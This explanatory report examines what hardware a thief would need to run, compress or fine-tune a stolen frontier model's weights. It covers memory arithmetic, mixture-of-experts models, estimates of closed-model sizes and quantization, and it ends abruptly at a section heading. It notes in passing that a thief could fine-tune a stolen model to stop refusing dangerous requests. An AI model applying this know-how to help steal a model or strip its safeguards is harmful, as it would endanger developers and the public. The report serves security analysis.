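# Can a stolen frontier AI model be run, fine-tuned or retrained outside a datacenter?

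## What is in a stolen model's weights, and what does it take to run them?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The code is fairly short, and much of it is public. The difference between a good model and a bad one is mostly in the weights, also called parameters, which are billions or trillions of numbers that the developer's computers adjusted little by little over weeks or months of training on enormous amounts of text. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting AI companies from hostile states, described weights as "massive matrices", which is about right. A weights file consists of tables of numbers, with almost nothing in it that a person could read.

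A model's weights are stored as ordinary files. The weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, take up about 1.56 terabytes in 96 pieces, according to Lambda, a cloud company that rents out hardware to run them. They fit on a single external hard disk.

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone may download it. The strongest models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are closed. Customers send text to the company's servers and get text back, but the model's files stay on the company's systems. Frontier models, the most capable models of their time, can be open-weight or closed. If a thief copies a closed model's files, the company cannot recall them, and what the thief can do with them depends largely on the hardware the thief can find.

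### Why companies guard the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, was the first full statement of the problem. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The report focuses on weights because they are the product of everything expensive about a model, including the computing, the training data and the improvements in method. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and took thousands of GPU-years (a GPU is the kind of chip that does most AI arithmetic). Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million. A rival without the weights would have to pay for all of that again to reproduce such a model.

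According to RAND, a thief with a copy of the weights needs only two more things to run the model. One is the architecture, which specifies how the numbers fit together and which the thief might work out from the structure of the weights. The other is enough computing power for inference, which means running the finished model to get output. RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, the $78 million spent on training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

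That comparison is central to the worry, but it is slightly oversimplified. Half a cent is a plausible cost on busy datacenter machines that serve many customers at once. Someone with a gaming PC would not get that price, and may not be able to run the model at a useful speed.

*Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the RAND report's lead author, who separated two worries. In a contest between states, a stolen model loses value as newer ones appear, though it might still give the thief years of advantage. The risk of misuse doesn't fade in the same way, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its maker has released a better one. Nevo also pointed out that the company's usual protections stop working after a theft, since nobody monitors the requests and the thief can train the model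 to stop refusing dangerous ones.

The companies share the concern, at least on paper. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* includes preventing theft of its models among its security goals. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote about "model theft" in June, but it mostly meant distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers without obtaining the weights.

### One question, from prompt to answer

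Suppose a user types a question of 1,000 tokens into a model whose weights are already in memory. The work happens in two phases.

In the first stage, prefill, the machine runs all 1,000 tokens through the model's layers together. The chip uses each weight it fetches from memory 1,000 times, once for each token, so its arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs. Prefill also creates a KV cache, a working memory with an entry for every token at every layer, which the model uses as it generates text.

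In the next stage, decode, the machine produces one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next. The chip uses each weight only once per token, and it must read the weights from memory again for every token because its own fast storage is far too small to hold them. A 500-token answer therefore requires reading the weights 500 times. Decode speed is limited by memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that the chip can read from its memory. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) likewise finds that prefill is often limited by compute and decode by memory.

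Prefill and decode differ so much that different machines can be best at each. Willison, in *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference*, described how the company EXO Labs linked two small desktop computers in October 2025. The Nvidia machine had nearly four times the arithmetic speed of the Apple one, which had three times the memory bandwidth (819 gigabytes per second against 273). EXO ran prefill on the Nvidia machine, sent the KV cache over a network cable, and ran decode on the Apple machine. This made a small model run 2.8 times as fast.

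In most models the KV cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. A 10,000-token document followed by a 1,000-token answer leaves entries for 11,000 tokens. imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?* explains that ten users with ten conversations need ten caches but only one copy of the weights. This lowers a large provider's costs, because each time the chip fetches a weight, it can use it for all the users it is serving at once. A thief working alone has no other users to spread the cost of each fetch across.

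### Fewer bytes for each token

For one user, the speed of decode comes close to a simple division:

tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

Faster memory helps, obviously. So does anything that shrinks the second number, and two techniques do most of that work.

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 235 billion weights, which fill 470 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each. A common 4-bit version fills 134 gigabytes, slightly more than a quarter, because it keeps some weights at higher precision. The smaller version fits in less memory and the chip has less to read for each token, but rounding introduces some error.

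The other technique is mixture of experts. A conventional, "dense" model uses every weight for every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits much of each layer into many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3-235B has 128 experts per layer and uses eight per token. It stores 235 billion parameters, but only about 22 billion are active for any one token, so at 4 bits the chip reads around 12 gigabytes per token instead of 134. Kimi K3 uses a smaller share of its parameters, with 104 billion active out of 2.8 trillion.

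A mixture-of-experts model's total parameters determine how much memory a machine needs, and its active parameters determine how fast that memory must be. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) build on this in *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference*. They put the price of ordinary computer memory at about $3 per gigabyte and that of the stacked memory on datacenter chips at about $30, so a terabyte costs roughly $3,000 or $30,000. (Ma and Patterson note that all memory prices surged in 2026, so the gap is a safer guide than the exact prices.) A mixture-of-experts model can keep most of its parameters in the cheaper memory. For datacenter operators, the design has drawbacks as well as benefits, because it needs more memory and more traffic between chips. A single user, whose tokens each use only a few experts, gets most of the benefit.

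When a model does not fit in fast memory, software can keep part of it in slower memory or on disk and fetch the pieces as needed, which is called offloading. *Cacheable by Design?* (Suram, 2026) tested this with the 134-gigabyte Qwen3 on one ordinary desktop PC. The last column below gives the result of the division above, assuming every weight came from a single kind of memory.

| Memory in Suram's PC | Capacity | Bandwidth | Ceiling on speed |
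|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics card | 8 GB | 448 GB/s | 37 tokens/s |
| Main memory | 32 GB | 50 GB/s | 4 tokens/s |
| Solid-state disk | whole model fits | 2.4 GB/s | 0.2 tokens/s |

About 70% of the model had to stay on the disk, so reading from it took most of the time. Suram measured 0.13 tokens per second from a cold start and 0.44 once the machine had warmed up. The paper describes this as exact agreement with the formula, but the cold figure is below the predicted 0.2 and the warm one is about double it, presumably because some of the weights were by then in faster memory. The formula does give the right order of magnitude. Even at 0.44 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes 19 minutes. Cloud services commonly aim for at least 20 tokens per second for each user.

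### Running, fine-tuning, retraining

Running a stolen model, without fine-tuning or retraining it, takes enough memory to hold the weights, enough memory bandwidth to read them at a usable speed, and some extra memory for the KV cache.

A thief may also want to change how the model behaves, for example to stop it refusing requests or to teach it a specialised skill. This can be done by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small amount of data. Fine-tuning needs more memory than running the model. The machine passes each example forward through the model, then works backward to calculate how each weight being trained should change, and it must store the intermediate results and several extra numbers per trained weight. A method called LoRA avoids much of this extra memory use by leaving the original weights alone and training a small set of added ones, but the machine must still hold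 the model itself.

Training the model further on a large scale, or training a new one, is a different task. RAND's figure of thousands of GPU-years for GPT-4 refers to this kind of training, and the chips have to exchange results constantly during it. The stolen file gives a head start to someone who continues training from it, but is much less help to someone starting from scratch, who needs the developer's methods. According to a later RAND report on protecting such know-how, those methods are spread across code, documents and people's heads. Thiergart treats them as a separate target for theft that is harder to guard than the weights, because a valuable trick may be only a couple of lines of code.

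How far a thief gets with any of this depends on the hardware at hand, and four settings cover most of the range.

A datacenter cluster consists of many servers, or nodes, joined by a very fast network. Each node typically holds eight accelerators, which are GPUs or other chips built for AI arithmetic. Two nodes are enough to make a small cluster. In the engineering report *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, Kimi K3 needed two nodes of Nvidia H200 chips, with about 103 gigabytes of weights on each chip.

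The next step down is a single eight-accelerator node, which cloud companies rent out. Together, eight H200s have about 1.1 terabytes of fast memory, which is plenty for most open models but too little for Kimi K3.

A home cluster can be as small as two desktop computers joined by a cable. InfoQ (2025) reported that the engineer Awni Hannun ran Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, on two Apple desktops at 15 tokens per second. The single machine that Wang and colleagues used belongs in the same class. It has two server processors, a lot of ordinary memory and one or two gaming graphics cards.

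The single consumer computer is a PC like Suram's, with one graphics card and a disk.

### Open models as stand-ins

Outsiders cannot time a closed frontier model on desktop computers, and the companies generally do not publish their models' sizes, so the public evidence comes from open-weight models. These are good stand-ins for questions about hardware, because dividing memory bandwidth by the bytes read per token gives an estimate of speed whoever trained the weights.

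They are also fairly close in ability. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* compares it with the strongest closed models available that July, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, Kimi K3 scored 88.3, against 88.0 for Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, it scored 43.5 without tools, against 53.3 for Claude Fable 5 and 44.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot AI said in its announcement that Kimi K3 trails both overall.

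Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones range from four to ten months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the closed frontier by four months on average. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Public questions can end up in training data, so the longer lag is probably more accurate. Tests on open models therefore understate what a stolen closed model could do, but they provide little evidence about whether it would be harder to run.

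Running a stolen closed model might well be harder than running Kimi K3. The closed model could be much larger, or have a larger active share. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work with 4-bit weights and published it for outsiders to use, whereas a closed developer has no reason to store its weights in a form that suits anyone else's machines. Open models also come with instructions and ready-made software, though these don't always work. The engineers who put Kimi K3 on H200s found that most of the official recipes were written for newer chips, and that one of the two software packages they tried had a memory bug that stopped the weights from loading. They could switch to the other package, which already supported the model, but there may be no public software that supports a stolen closed model.

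## How large are frontier models, and what hardware do they need?

Kimi K3 is a good place to start because its size is public. Moonshot AI's model card gives a total of 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and lists the dimensions of the model's parts, which is enough to work out where nearly all the weights are.

In 92 of the model's 93 layers, there are 896 experts, and the router picks 16 of them for each token. Each of these experts consists of three tables of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or about 33 million weights. Together, the experts in all 92 layers hold 2.72 trillion weights, about 97% of the model. The experts that process any one token hold only 49 billion. Each token also uses 55 billion weights in parts that every token passes through, such as attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it.

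Moonshot AI announced a successor to Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026 and published its weights in early November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage after pretraining in which a developer shapes a model's skills and behaviour. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the same as Kimi K3. The active count is also unchanged at about 104 billion, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese technology news report. The only structural change it describes is that some of the layers that attended to the whole text now use a kind of attention that needs less compute. Hardware figures for Kimi K3 should therefore hold, at least roughly, for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

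The scores of the newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, also better show what a model with 2.8 trillion parameters can do. Moonshot AI reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a harder version of the command-line test, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot AI plans to make its next flagship even larger, according to 虎嗅's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026).

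### How much memory the weights take

The memory a model needs is a simple sum:

memory ≈ parameters × bytes per parameter + KV cache + working space

At 4 bits (half a byte) each, 2.8 trillion parameters should take 1.4 terabytes. Kimi K3's files are about 11% larger, at 1.56 terabytes. Part of the difference comes from the number format, MXFP4, which stores an extra 8-bit scaling factor for every block of 32 weights. That makes 4.25 bits per weight, or 1.45 terabytes for all the experts. The other 55 billion weights take up the remaining 110 gigabytes or so, which is two bytes each, so Moonshot AI seems to have left them at 16 bits and compressed only the experts.

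The table compares the fast memory of common sets of chips with the 1.56 terabytes.

| Chips | Fast memory in total | Room for Kimi K3's weights? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 Nvidia H200 | 1.1 TB | No |
| 8 Nvidia B200 | 1.5 TB | No |
| 8 Nvidia B300 | 2.3 TB | Yes, in one server |
| 8 AMD MI355X | 2.3 TB | Yes, in one server |
| 16 Nvidia H200 | 2.3 TB | Yes, in two servers |
| 16 Nvidia B200 | 3.1 TB | Yes, in two servers |

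Eight B200s are only about 25 gigabytes short of the memory needed to hold the weights, before counting any cache or working space. Nine could hold them, but servers usually come with eight chips, so the practical minimum on that generation is 16. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* gives the same figure. vLLM is a widely used open-source program for running large models, and its developers published this account when the weights came out. Their setup guide, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, lists eight GB300s or eight AMD chips as the minimum. A GB300 pairs a B300-class GPU with an Nvidia processor, and Nvidia sells them in racks of 72 GPUs.

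vLLM's developers wrote that Kimi K3 "can barely fit" in one B300 server. The weights leave several hundred gigabytes free, which may sound like plenty. It is tight for a company with many conversations to cache at once, since Kimi K3 accepts texts of up to a million tokens. One person using the whole server would have room to spare.

Kimi K3 also has an unusually small cache for long texts. In 69 of its 93 layers it uses Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it with each new token. Only the other 24 layers keep an entry for every token. vLLM's developers say one layer's summary takes roughly as much memory as the cache for "a few thousand tokens". If that means 3,000, a text of 100,000 tokens needs 2.4 million entries for the 24 ordinary layers and the equivalent of about 0.2 million for the rest. That is a little over a quarter of the 9.3 million entries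 needed if all 93 layers kept one for every token. A closed model without a design like this would need more memory for the same text, even with the same number of parameters.

### How fast it runs in a datacenter

With one user and no special tricks, vLLM's developers measured 111 tokens per second on eight GB300 chips and 118 on sixteen, so doubling the hardware made the model only 6% faster. Memory bandwidth cannot be the limit here, because each chip reads about 8 terabytes per second. Eight chips could therefore read 52 gigabytes (104 billion weights at half a byte each) more than 1,200 times a second.

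The limit is coordination between the chips. At 111 tokens per second, they have nine milliseconds per token, or less than a tenth of a millisecond per layer, and they must stop more than once in each layer to combine their partial results. At that speed, even small overheads matter. vLLM's developers cut the time one routine spent preparing data for the attention layers from 0.87 milliseconds to 0.034 milliseconds, and the whole system ran about 6% faster.

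Speculative decoding avoids some of this delay. A much smaller draft model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. It keeps the predictions before the first one it rejects and generates the next token itself. Checking seven tokens together takes far less time than generating seven in turn, because the chips go through the layers and the chip-to-chip coordination only once. A wrong prediction wastes time but does not make the answer worse, since the large model determines which tokens are kept.

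For Kimi K3, vLLM's partner Inferact trained a draft model that proposes seven tokens at a time. The draft model raised the speed for one user from 111 to 331 tokens per second on eight chips, and from 118 to 370 on sixteen. It helps more when the text is predictable. Coding and similar tasks yielded about 4.7 accepted tokens per pass, and creative writing about 2.6. The published speed-test commands use predictable text, so 370 tokens per second is closer to a best case than an average.

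These speeds are for a single user and make poor use of the chips. At 111 tokens per second, each of the eight chips produces about 14. In vLLM's high-throughput settings, with many users at once, throughput exceeds 2,000 tokens per second per chip, though that count may include prompt tokens. Serving many users takes more memory for caches and a different division of the work, in which each chip keeps its own set of experts and tokens are sent to the chips that hold the experts they need. Moonshot AI therefore advises using 64 or more accelerators, which makes sense for a company with customers. A thief who wants answers for one person, or for a few programs running at once, can manage with one server of eight recent chips or two servers of older ones.

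### What ordinary server memory allows

Someone without datacenter chips can put the weights in the ordinary memory of a large server, and the division from the previous section then gives a ceiling on speed. A server processor with twelve channels of fast DDR5 memory reads about 576 gigabytes per second. If Kimi K3 needs 52 gigabytes per token, then:

576 GB/s ÷ 52 GB ≈ 11 tokens per second

That figure is an upper limit for any software that reads the same bytes, and real programs will be slower. It also assumes that every active weight takes 4 bits, which does not seem to be true of the published files. The experts for one token take up about 26 gigabytes, and the 55 billion weights that every token uses take up about 110 gigabytes at 16 bits. Reading 136 gigabytes per token lowers the limit to about 4 tokens per second.

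Converting the weights used for every token to 4 bits raises the ceiling back to 11 tokens per second, with some loss of quality. Those weights would then take up about 28 gigabytes, which fits on one high-end graphics card. If the card does that part of the work, the server's own memory has to supply only the experts, and its ceiling rises to about 22 tokens per second. The active parameter count is therefore only a rough guide to speed, which also depends on which weights are used for every token and how many bits each weight takes.

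Speculative decoding would help less on such a machine than it does in a datacenter. The model routes each guessed token to its own set of experts, so checking seven guesses requires reading many more expert weights than generating one token does. GB300 chips have spare memory bandwidth for those reads, but a server already limited by memory bandwidth doesn't.

Eleven tokens per second is faster than most people read, but Kimi K3 always writes out its reasoning before it answers, and vLLM's developers warn that it "thinks a lot". For a response of 5,000 tokens, including the reasoning, the user would wait about seven and a half minutes at 11 tokens per second, 42 seconds at 118 and 14 seconds at 370.

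### Estimating a closed model from its speed and price

Outsiders have to infer the sizes of closed models. For some years they usually did so from a model's serving speed and price, since small models are cheaper to run and easier to run fast.

Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, written for Epoch AI, used this method to argue that frontier models had shrunk. The article took GPT-4, released in March 2023, to have 1.8 trillion parameters. OpenAI originally charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4. The cheaper GPT-4 Turbo cost $30 and ran at up to 55 tokens per second. By late 2024 OpenAI was charging $10 for GPT-4o and serving it at 100 to 150 tokens per second. Erdil compared these prices and speeds with Epoch AI's estimates of the cost of running scaled-down copies of GPT-4 on H200 chips, and concluded that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters,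 about an eighth as many as GPT-4. Erdil guessed that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 400 billion, and thought the GPT-4o figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Those estimates are now dated. Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking, and gave about an 80% chance that most of the next generation would be larger than GPT-4.

Kimi K3 shows why it is hard to estimate a model's size from its speed. A draft model triples its speed for one user without changing Kimi K3 itself, so a customer who saw only the speed could easily mistake it for a much smaller model. Speed also gives little indication of the total number of parameters, since it depends mainly on the active ones. Kimi K3 has 27 parameters for every one it uses on a given token, and another model might have ten or fifty.

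### Estimating a closed model from what it remembers

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) instead estimates a model's size from its knowledge of obscure facts. A model can work out a sum, but it can only know the year a small museum opened if that fact is stored in its weights. Earlier research suggests that a model can store only about two to four bits of such facts per parameter, so one that can answer questions about very obscure facts probably has a lot of parameters.

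Li assembled 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of difficulty. The easiest tier includes the capital of Norway. The hardest includes the country where Tadekho Hill stands (Canada) and the research fields of rarely cited computer scientists. Li tested six models of increasing ability on the questions, from one with half a billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question's tier depends on the weakest model that answered it correctly, and the hardest tier contains the questions that all six got wrong.

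Li then tested 93 open-weight models of known size, from 135 million parameters to 1.6 trillion, and fitted a line:

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

Every tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to accuracy. Li used this line to estimate the size of closed models from their accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% of the questions correctly, averaged over the tiers. Subtracting 0.242 from 0.826 and dividing by 0.159 gives 3.67, and 10 to the power 3.67 is about 4,700. The line measures size in billions of parameters, so the estimate is about 4.7 trillion. The same calculation gives 3.5 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 80.5%.

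Using the line to estimate size from accuracy also magnifies errors. One percentage point of accuracy changes the estimated size by about 16%, and five points change it by a factor of two. Li tested the method by leaving out each open model in turn and predicting its size from the others. The predictions were within a factor of two for 72% of the models and within a factor of three for 86%, but some were much further off. The line gives about 490 billion parameters for Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, which has 70 billion, and about 18 billion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion. For closed models, Li gives a range from about a third of the estimate to about three times it, which should contain the true size nine times out of ten. The range for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters.

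For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy much better than the number of active parameters did. Accuracy is therefore more useful evidence here than speed or price, because the total determines how much memory a thief needs.

### The dispute over the estimates

In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, Li estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, with a range of about 3 to 29 trillion. The estimate spread quickly on Twitter. Two researchers who signed as Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis and found two problems that affected the result.

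One problem was the scoring. Li deducted a point for each wrong answer but nothing for a refusal. Small models give many confident wrong answers to hard questions, so some of their tier scores should have been negative. According to the paper, tier scores could go below zero, but the code raised every negative one to zero. This raised the smallest models' overall scores from −0.39 to about 0.05 and barely changed those of the large models. The fitted line was therefore too flat, so a slightly higher score at the top implied an enormous model.

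The other problem was that about 9% of the questions, mostly in the hard tiers, were ambiguous or had a wrong official answer. For example, the official answer to which country Cape Simpson is in was Greenland, though there are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica. After correcting both problems, Benjamin and Lawrence got about 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. They did not present this as the true size. They argued that an estimate is unreliable if it falls from 9.7 to 1.5 trillion when someone changes the scoring and drops some bad questions. They did confirm that larger open models reliably answer more of the questions.

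The 4.7 trillion figure comes from Li's revised paper, which responds to this criticism. It removes 89 questions and drops the penalty for wrong answers, so the disagreement about negative scores no longer arises. With the old penalty applied to the new data, Li estimates GPT-5.5 at 4.9 trillion if negative scores count as zero and 1.5 trillion if they stay negative. Counting negative scores as zero originally gave 9.7 trillion, so the change in scoring alone cannot explain why the estimate has halved.

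The best-supported estimate is 4.7 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence reached 1.5 trillion by scoring with the penalty and leaving negative scores alone. In Li's tests, that method predicted the sizes of the open models less accurately, with an error range of a factor of 5.4 either way, against 3.2 for the revised method. The two analyses still overlap, because 1.5 trillion is the bottom of Li's range.

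The data behind Li's line include only two model sizes of a trillion parameters or more, the one-trillion Kimi K2 models and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion, so every estimate above 1.6 trillion is an extrapolation. Kimi K3, which came out after Li's data end, would be an obvious test. The method also underestimates the size of models that tend to decline when unsure, because it scores a refusal the same as not knowing. Its estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 are 1.3 trillion, 538 billion and 236 billion parameters. Li does not think that Anthropic shrank the model by more than 80%. The later versions refuse more questions, which lowers their estimates.

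### What the range means in servers

The next table shows the hardware these estimates imply if a thief stores the model the way Moonshot AI stores Kimi K3, at about 0.56 bytes per parameter including the parts left at higher precision. The last two columns show how many eight-chip servers are needed to hold the weights in fast memory.

| Model and estimate | Parameters | Size of weights | B300 servers | H200 servers |
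|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (published) | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 TB | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5, low end | 1.5 trillion | 0.8 TB | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5, central | 3.5 trillion | 1.9 TB | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5, central | 4.7 trillion | 2.6 TB | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5, high end | 11.2 trillion | 6.2 TB | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5, high end | 15.1 trillion | 8.4 TB | 4 | 8 |

GPT-5.5's size is uncertain by a factor of ten, so it could need anywhere from one to four B300 servers. Even four is a small installation for an AI company. The uncertainty matters much more at home, because 0.8 terabytes fits in the memory of one large server and 8.4 terabytes does not.

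The table is optimistic in one respect, because the stolen file may hold 8 or 16 bits per weight. At 16 bits, a model with 4.7 trillion parameters takes up 9.4 terabytes. The thief would have to compress it before running it and accept any loss of quality.

Speed is harder to estimate, because Li's method does not measure how many parameters a closed model uses per token. If GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters and, like Kimi K3, uses just under 4% of them per token, that is about 175 billion. At 4 bits, the server with 576 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth would then generate at most 6 or 7 tokens per second. If the model used 10% of its parameters per token, the maximum would be about 2.5. Newer closed models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 came out after Li's tests, so there is no estimate of their total size either.

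## How far can a model be compressed before it gets worse?

The server counts above assume that a thief stores the weights at roughly 4 bits each, as Moonshot AI does with Kimi K3. Someone with less hardware would want to use fewer bits. The resulting loss of quality depends on the compression method and the task.

### Rounding the weights

Suppose a file contains the weights 0.33, −0.12, 0.04 and −0.70. Four bits allow 16 values, and a simple scheme uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7. The compression program divides the largest weight, ignoring its sign, by 7 to get a scale of 0.1. It then divides every weight by that scale, which gives 3.3, −1.2, 0.4 and −7, and rounds the results to 3, −1, 0 and −7. The compressed file holds those four whole numbers and one copy of the scale. To run the model, the software multiplies the numbers by the scale and gets 0.3, −0.1, 0 and −0.7.

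A common measure of the damage compares the errors with the weights themselves:

weight error = √(sum of squared errors) ÷ √(sum of squared weights)

Here the errors are 0.03, 0.02, 0.04 and 0, so the weight error is about 7%. At 2 bits the same scheme allows only the values −1, 0 and 1, so the scale becomes 0.7, the first three weights round to zero, and the weight error rises to 45%.

| Bits per weight | Possible values | Error on the four weights | Size of 2.8 trillion weights |
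|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | the original | 5.6 TB |
| 8 | 256 | 0.3% | 2.8 TB |
| 4 | 16 | 7% | 1.4 TB |
| 3 | 8 | 20% | 1.05 TB |
| 2 | 4 | 45% | 0.7 TB |

Each step of the model's arithmetic adds up thousands of products, and many of the errors from compression cancel, so a weight error of 7% doesn't make the answers 7% worse.

In the example, one large weight did most of the harm by stretching the scale until its neighbours rounded to zero. This happens in real models too. In *Kimi K3 GGUF* (GGUF is a file format for compressed models), qtum tried two formats about this crude on Kimi K3, one of which keeps only the sign of each weight, and the model became unusable. Better methods start with calibration, which means running sample text through the model to find the weights that affect the output most. They then round those weights more carefully. They also leave the most sensitive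 parts at higher precision, so a file labelled "2-bit" usually averages more than 2 bits per weight.

### Training a model to work at 4 bits

Post-training quantization rounds a model's weights after training. In quantization-aware training, the developer also rounds the weights during training. The model computes its answers with the rounded weights, and the training program adjusts the precise weights until their rounded versions work well.

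Google released versions of its Gemma 3 models trained this way. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed versions of open models, tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. According to Unsloth's *Dynamic 3.0 GGUFs*, the 12-billion-parameter model scored 67.07% at 4 bits and 67.15% at 16. The 27-billion-parameter model scored slightly under one point lower at 4 bits than at 16.

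Moonshot AI used quantization-aware training on Kimi K3, starting with supervised fine-tuning, the stage after pretraining in which a model learns from example answers. It applied this training only to the experts, which matches the list of 4-bit weights in *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8* (2026), an outside conversion of the model.

Converting older 16-bit models to 4-bit could shrink them to about a quarter of their size with little harm. Kimi K3's download is already 4-bit, so the same step saves almost nothing. Unsloth's "4-bit" version takes up 1.51 terabytes, against 1.56 for an exact copy. In a discussion on Moonshot AI's download page, someone who writes hardware guides insisted that the files were 16-bit and that a 4-bit version would run on eight H100 chips, which have 640 gigabytes of memory between them. Another user corrected them.

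A stolen closed model could be stored at about 4 bits per weight or at 16. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another Chinese open-weight model, is close to 4 bits. Unsloth's *DeepSeek V4* lists the exact copy at 162 gigabytes, only 7 more than the 4-bit version. Alibaba's largest Qwen3.8 model, with 2.4 trillion parameters, takes up 4.9 terabytes at full precision according to Unsloth, which is 16 bits per weight. A closed developer pays for the memory it uses to serve customers, so it has a good reason to train its model for 4 bits, as Moonshot AI did. It may also keep a 16-bit copy for further training. A thief who compressed that copy to 4 bits would lose very little quality if the developer had trained the model for that format.

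### Three bits and fewer

The WASTE program runs Kimi K3 on a laptop by reading experts from disk as it needs them. Bambini announced it in *The WASTE inference engine* shortly after Moonshot AI released the weights. Its converter stores the experts at 3 bits per weight, reducing the model to 982 GiB (1.05 terabytes).

The converter uses vector quantization, which rounds weights in groups. It splits each expert into groups of eight weights. For each layer, it builds three codebooks, each a list of 256 typical patterns of eight numbers. For each group, it finds the closest pattern in the first codebook and subtracts it, then finds the pattern in the second codebook closest to what remains and subtracts that, and then finds the closest match in the third. The file stores only the three positions for each group. Each position takes 8 bits, so eight weights take 24 bits, or 3 bits each. To restore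 the group, the program adds the three patterns together. Vector quantization is usually more accurate than rounding each weight separately at the same size, because the patterns can follow how the weights are distributed.

In a discussion on Moonshot AI's download page, WASTE's developers gave the weight error as 19.4%, against 15.2% if they stored the experts at 4 bits. They decided that reducing the error by about four points did not justify reading a third more data per token. The 15.2% presumably comes from converting the experts to a different 4-bit format, since keeping Moonshot AI's own would add no error.

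The rest of the model, which every token uses, tolerated less compression. When Bambini cut those weights from 4 bits to 3, the output collapsed. Bambini attributes this to Moonshot AI having trained only the experts for low precision. Another experiment gave less important experts fewer bits than the others. The error was nearly the same for every expert, so choosing them by importance worked only slightly better than choosing at random.

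The developers also report that WASTE's output scores match those of a reference program to within 0.0000036. The match shows that WASTE does its arithmetic correctly, but it would be just as close if the compression had ruined the model. The reference program must have been running the same compressed weights, because weights that are 19% off could hardly match the original's scores so closely. A user who reviewed the code with the help of an AI model mistakenly listed the match as a measure of the compression's impact.

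Two common measures of the harm from compression compare the compressed model's next-token predictions with the original's. Top-1 agreement is how often both models rank the same token first. KL divergence measures how far apart their probabilities are, and is zero if they are identical. Unsloth published both for its versions of Kimi K3. The average bits in the table are calculated from the file sizes.

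| Size of Kimi K3 version | Average bits per weight | Top-1 agreement | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 861 GB | 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.18 |
| 711 GB | 2.0 | 84.1% | 0.38 |
| 649 GB | 1.9 | 81.2% | 0.48 |
| 594 GB | 1.7 | 78.9% | 0.56 |

*Measuring Model Quantisation Quality with KL Divergence* (2026) gives a rough scale, based on Qwen models, in which a KL divergence of 0.01 to 0.05 is typical of 4-bit files and the text is likely to differ obviously above 0.1. All four versions are above 0.1. The compression method also matters a lot at these sizes. Unsloth found that someone else's 725-gigabyte version had about 45 times the perplexity of its own 711-gigabyte one. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between, so higher is worse.

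Next-token measurements are a weak guide to whether a model still works. The *WARP* project (formerly WASTE) ran Kimi K3 with 4 experts per token instead of 16. The KL divergence was 0.118, lower than for any of Unsloth's versions (though on different text), yet the model stopped following the prompt within a few tokens. Unsloth found something similar with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. A 1-bit version matched the original on 77% of single tokens but reproduced a full 32-token stretch only 8% of the time.

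### Removing experts

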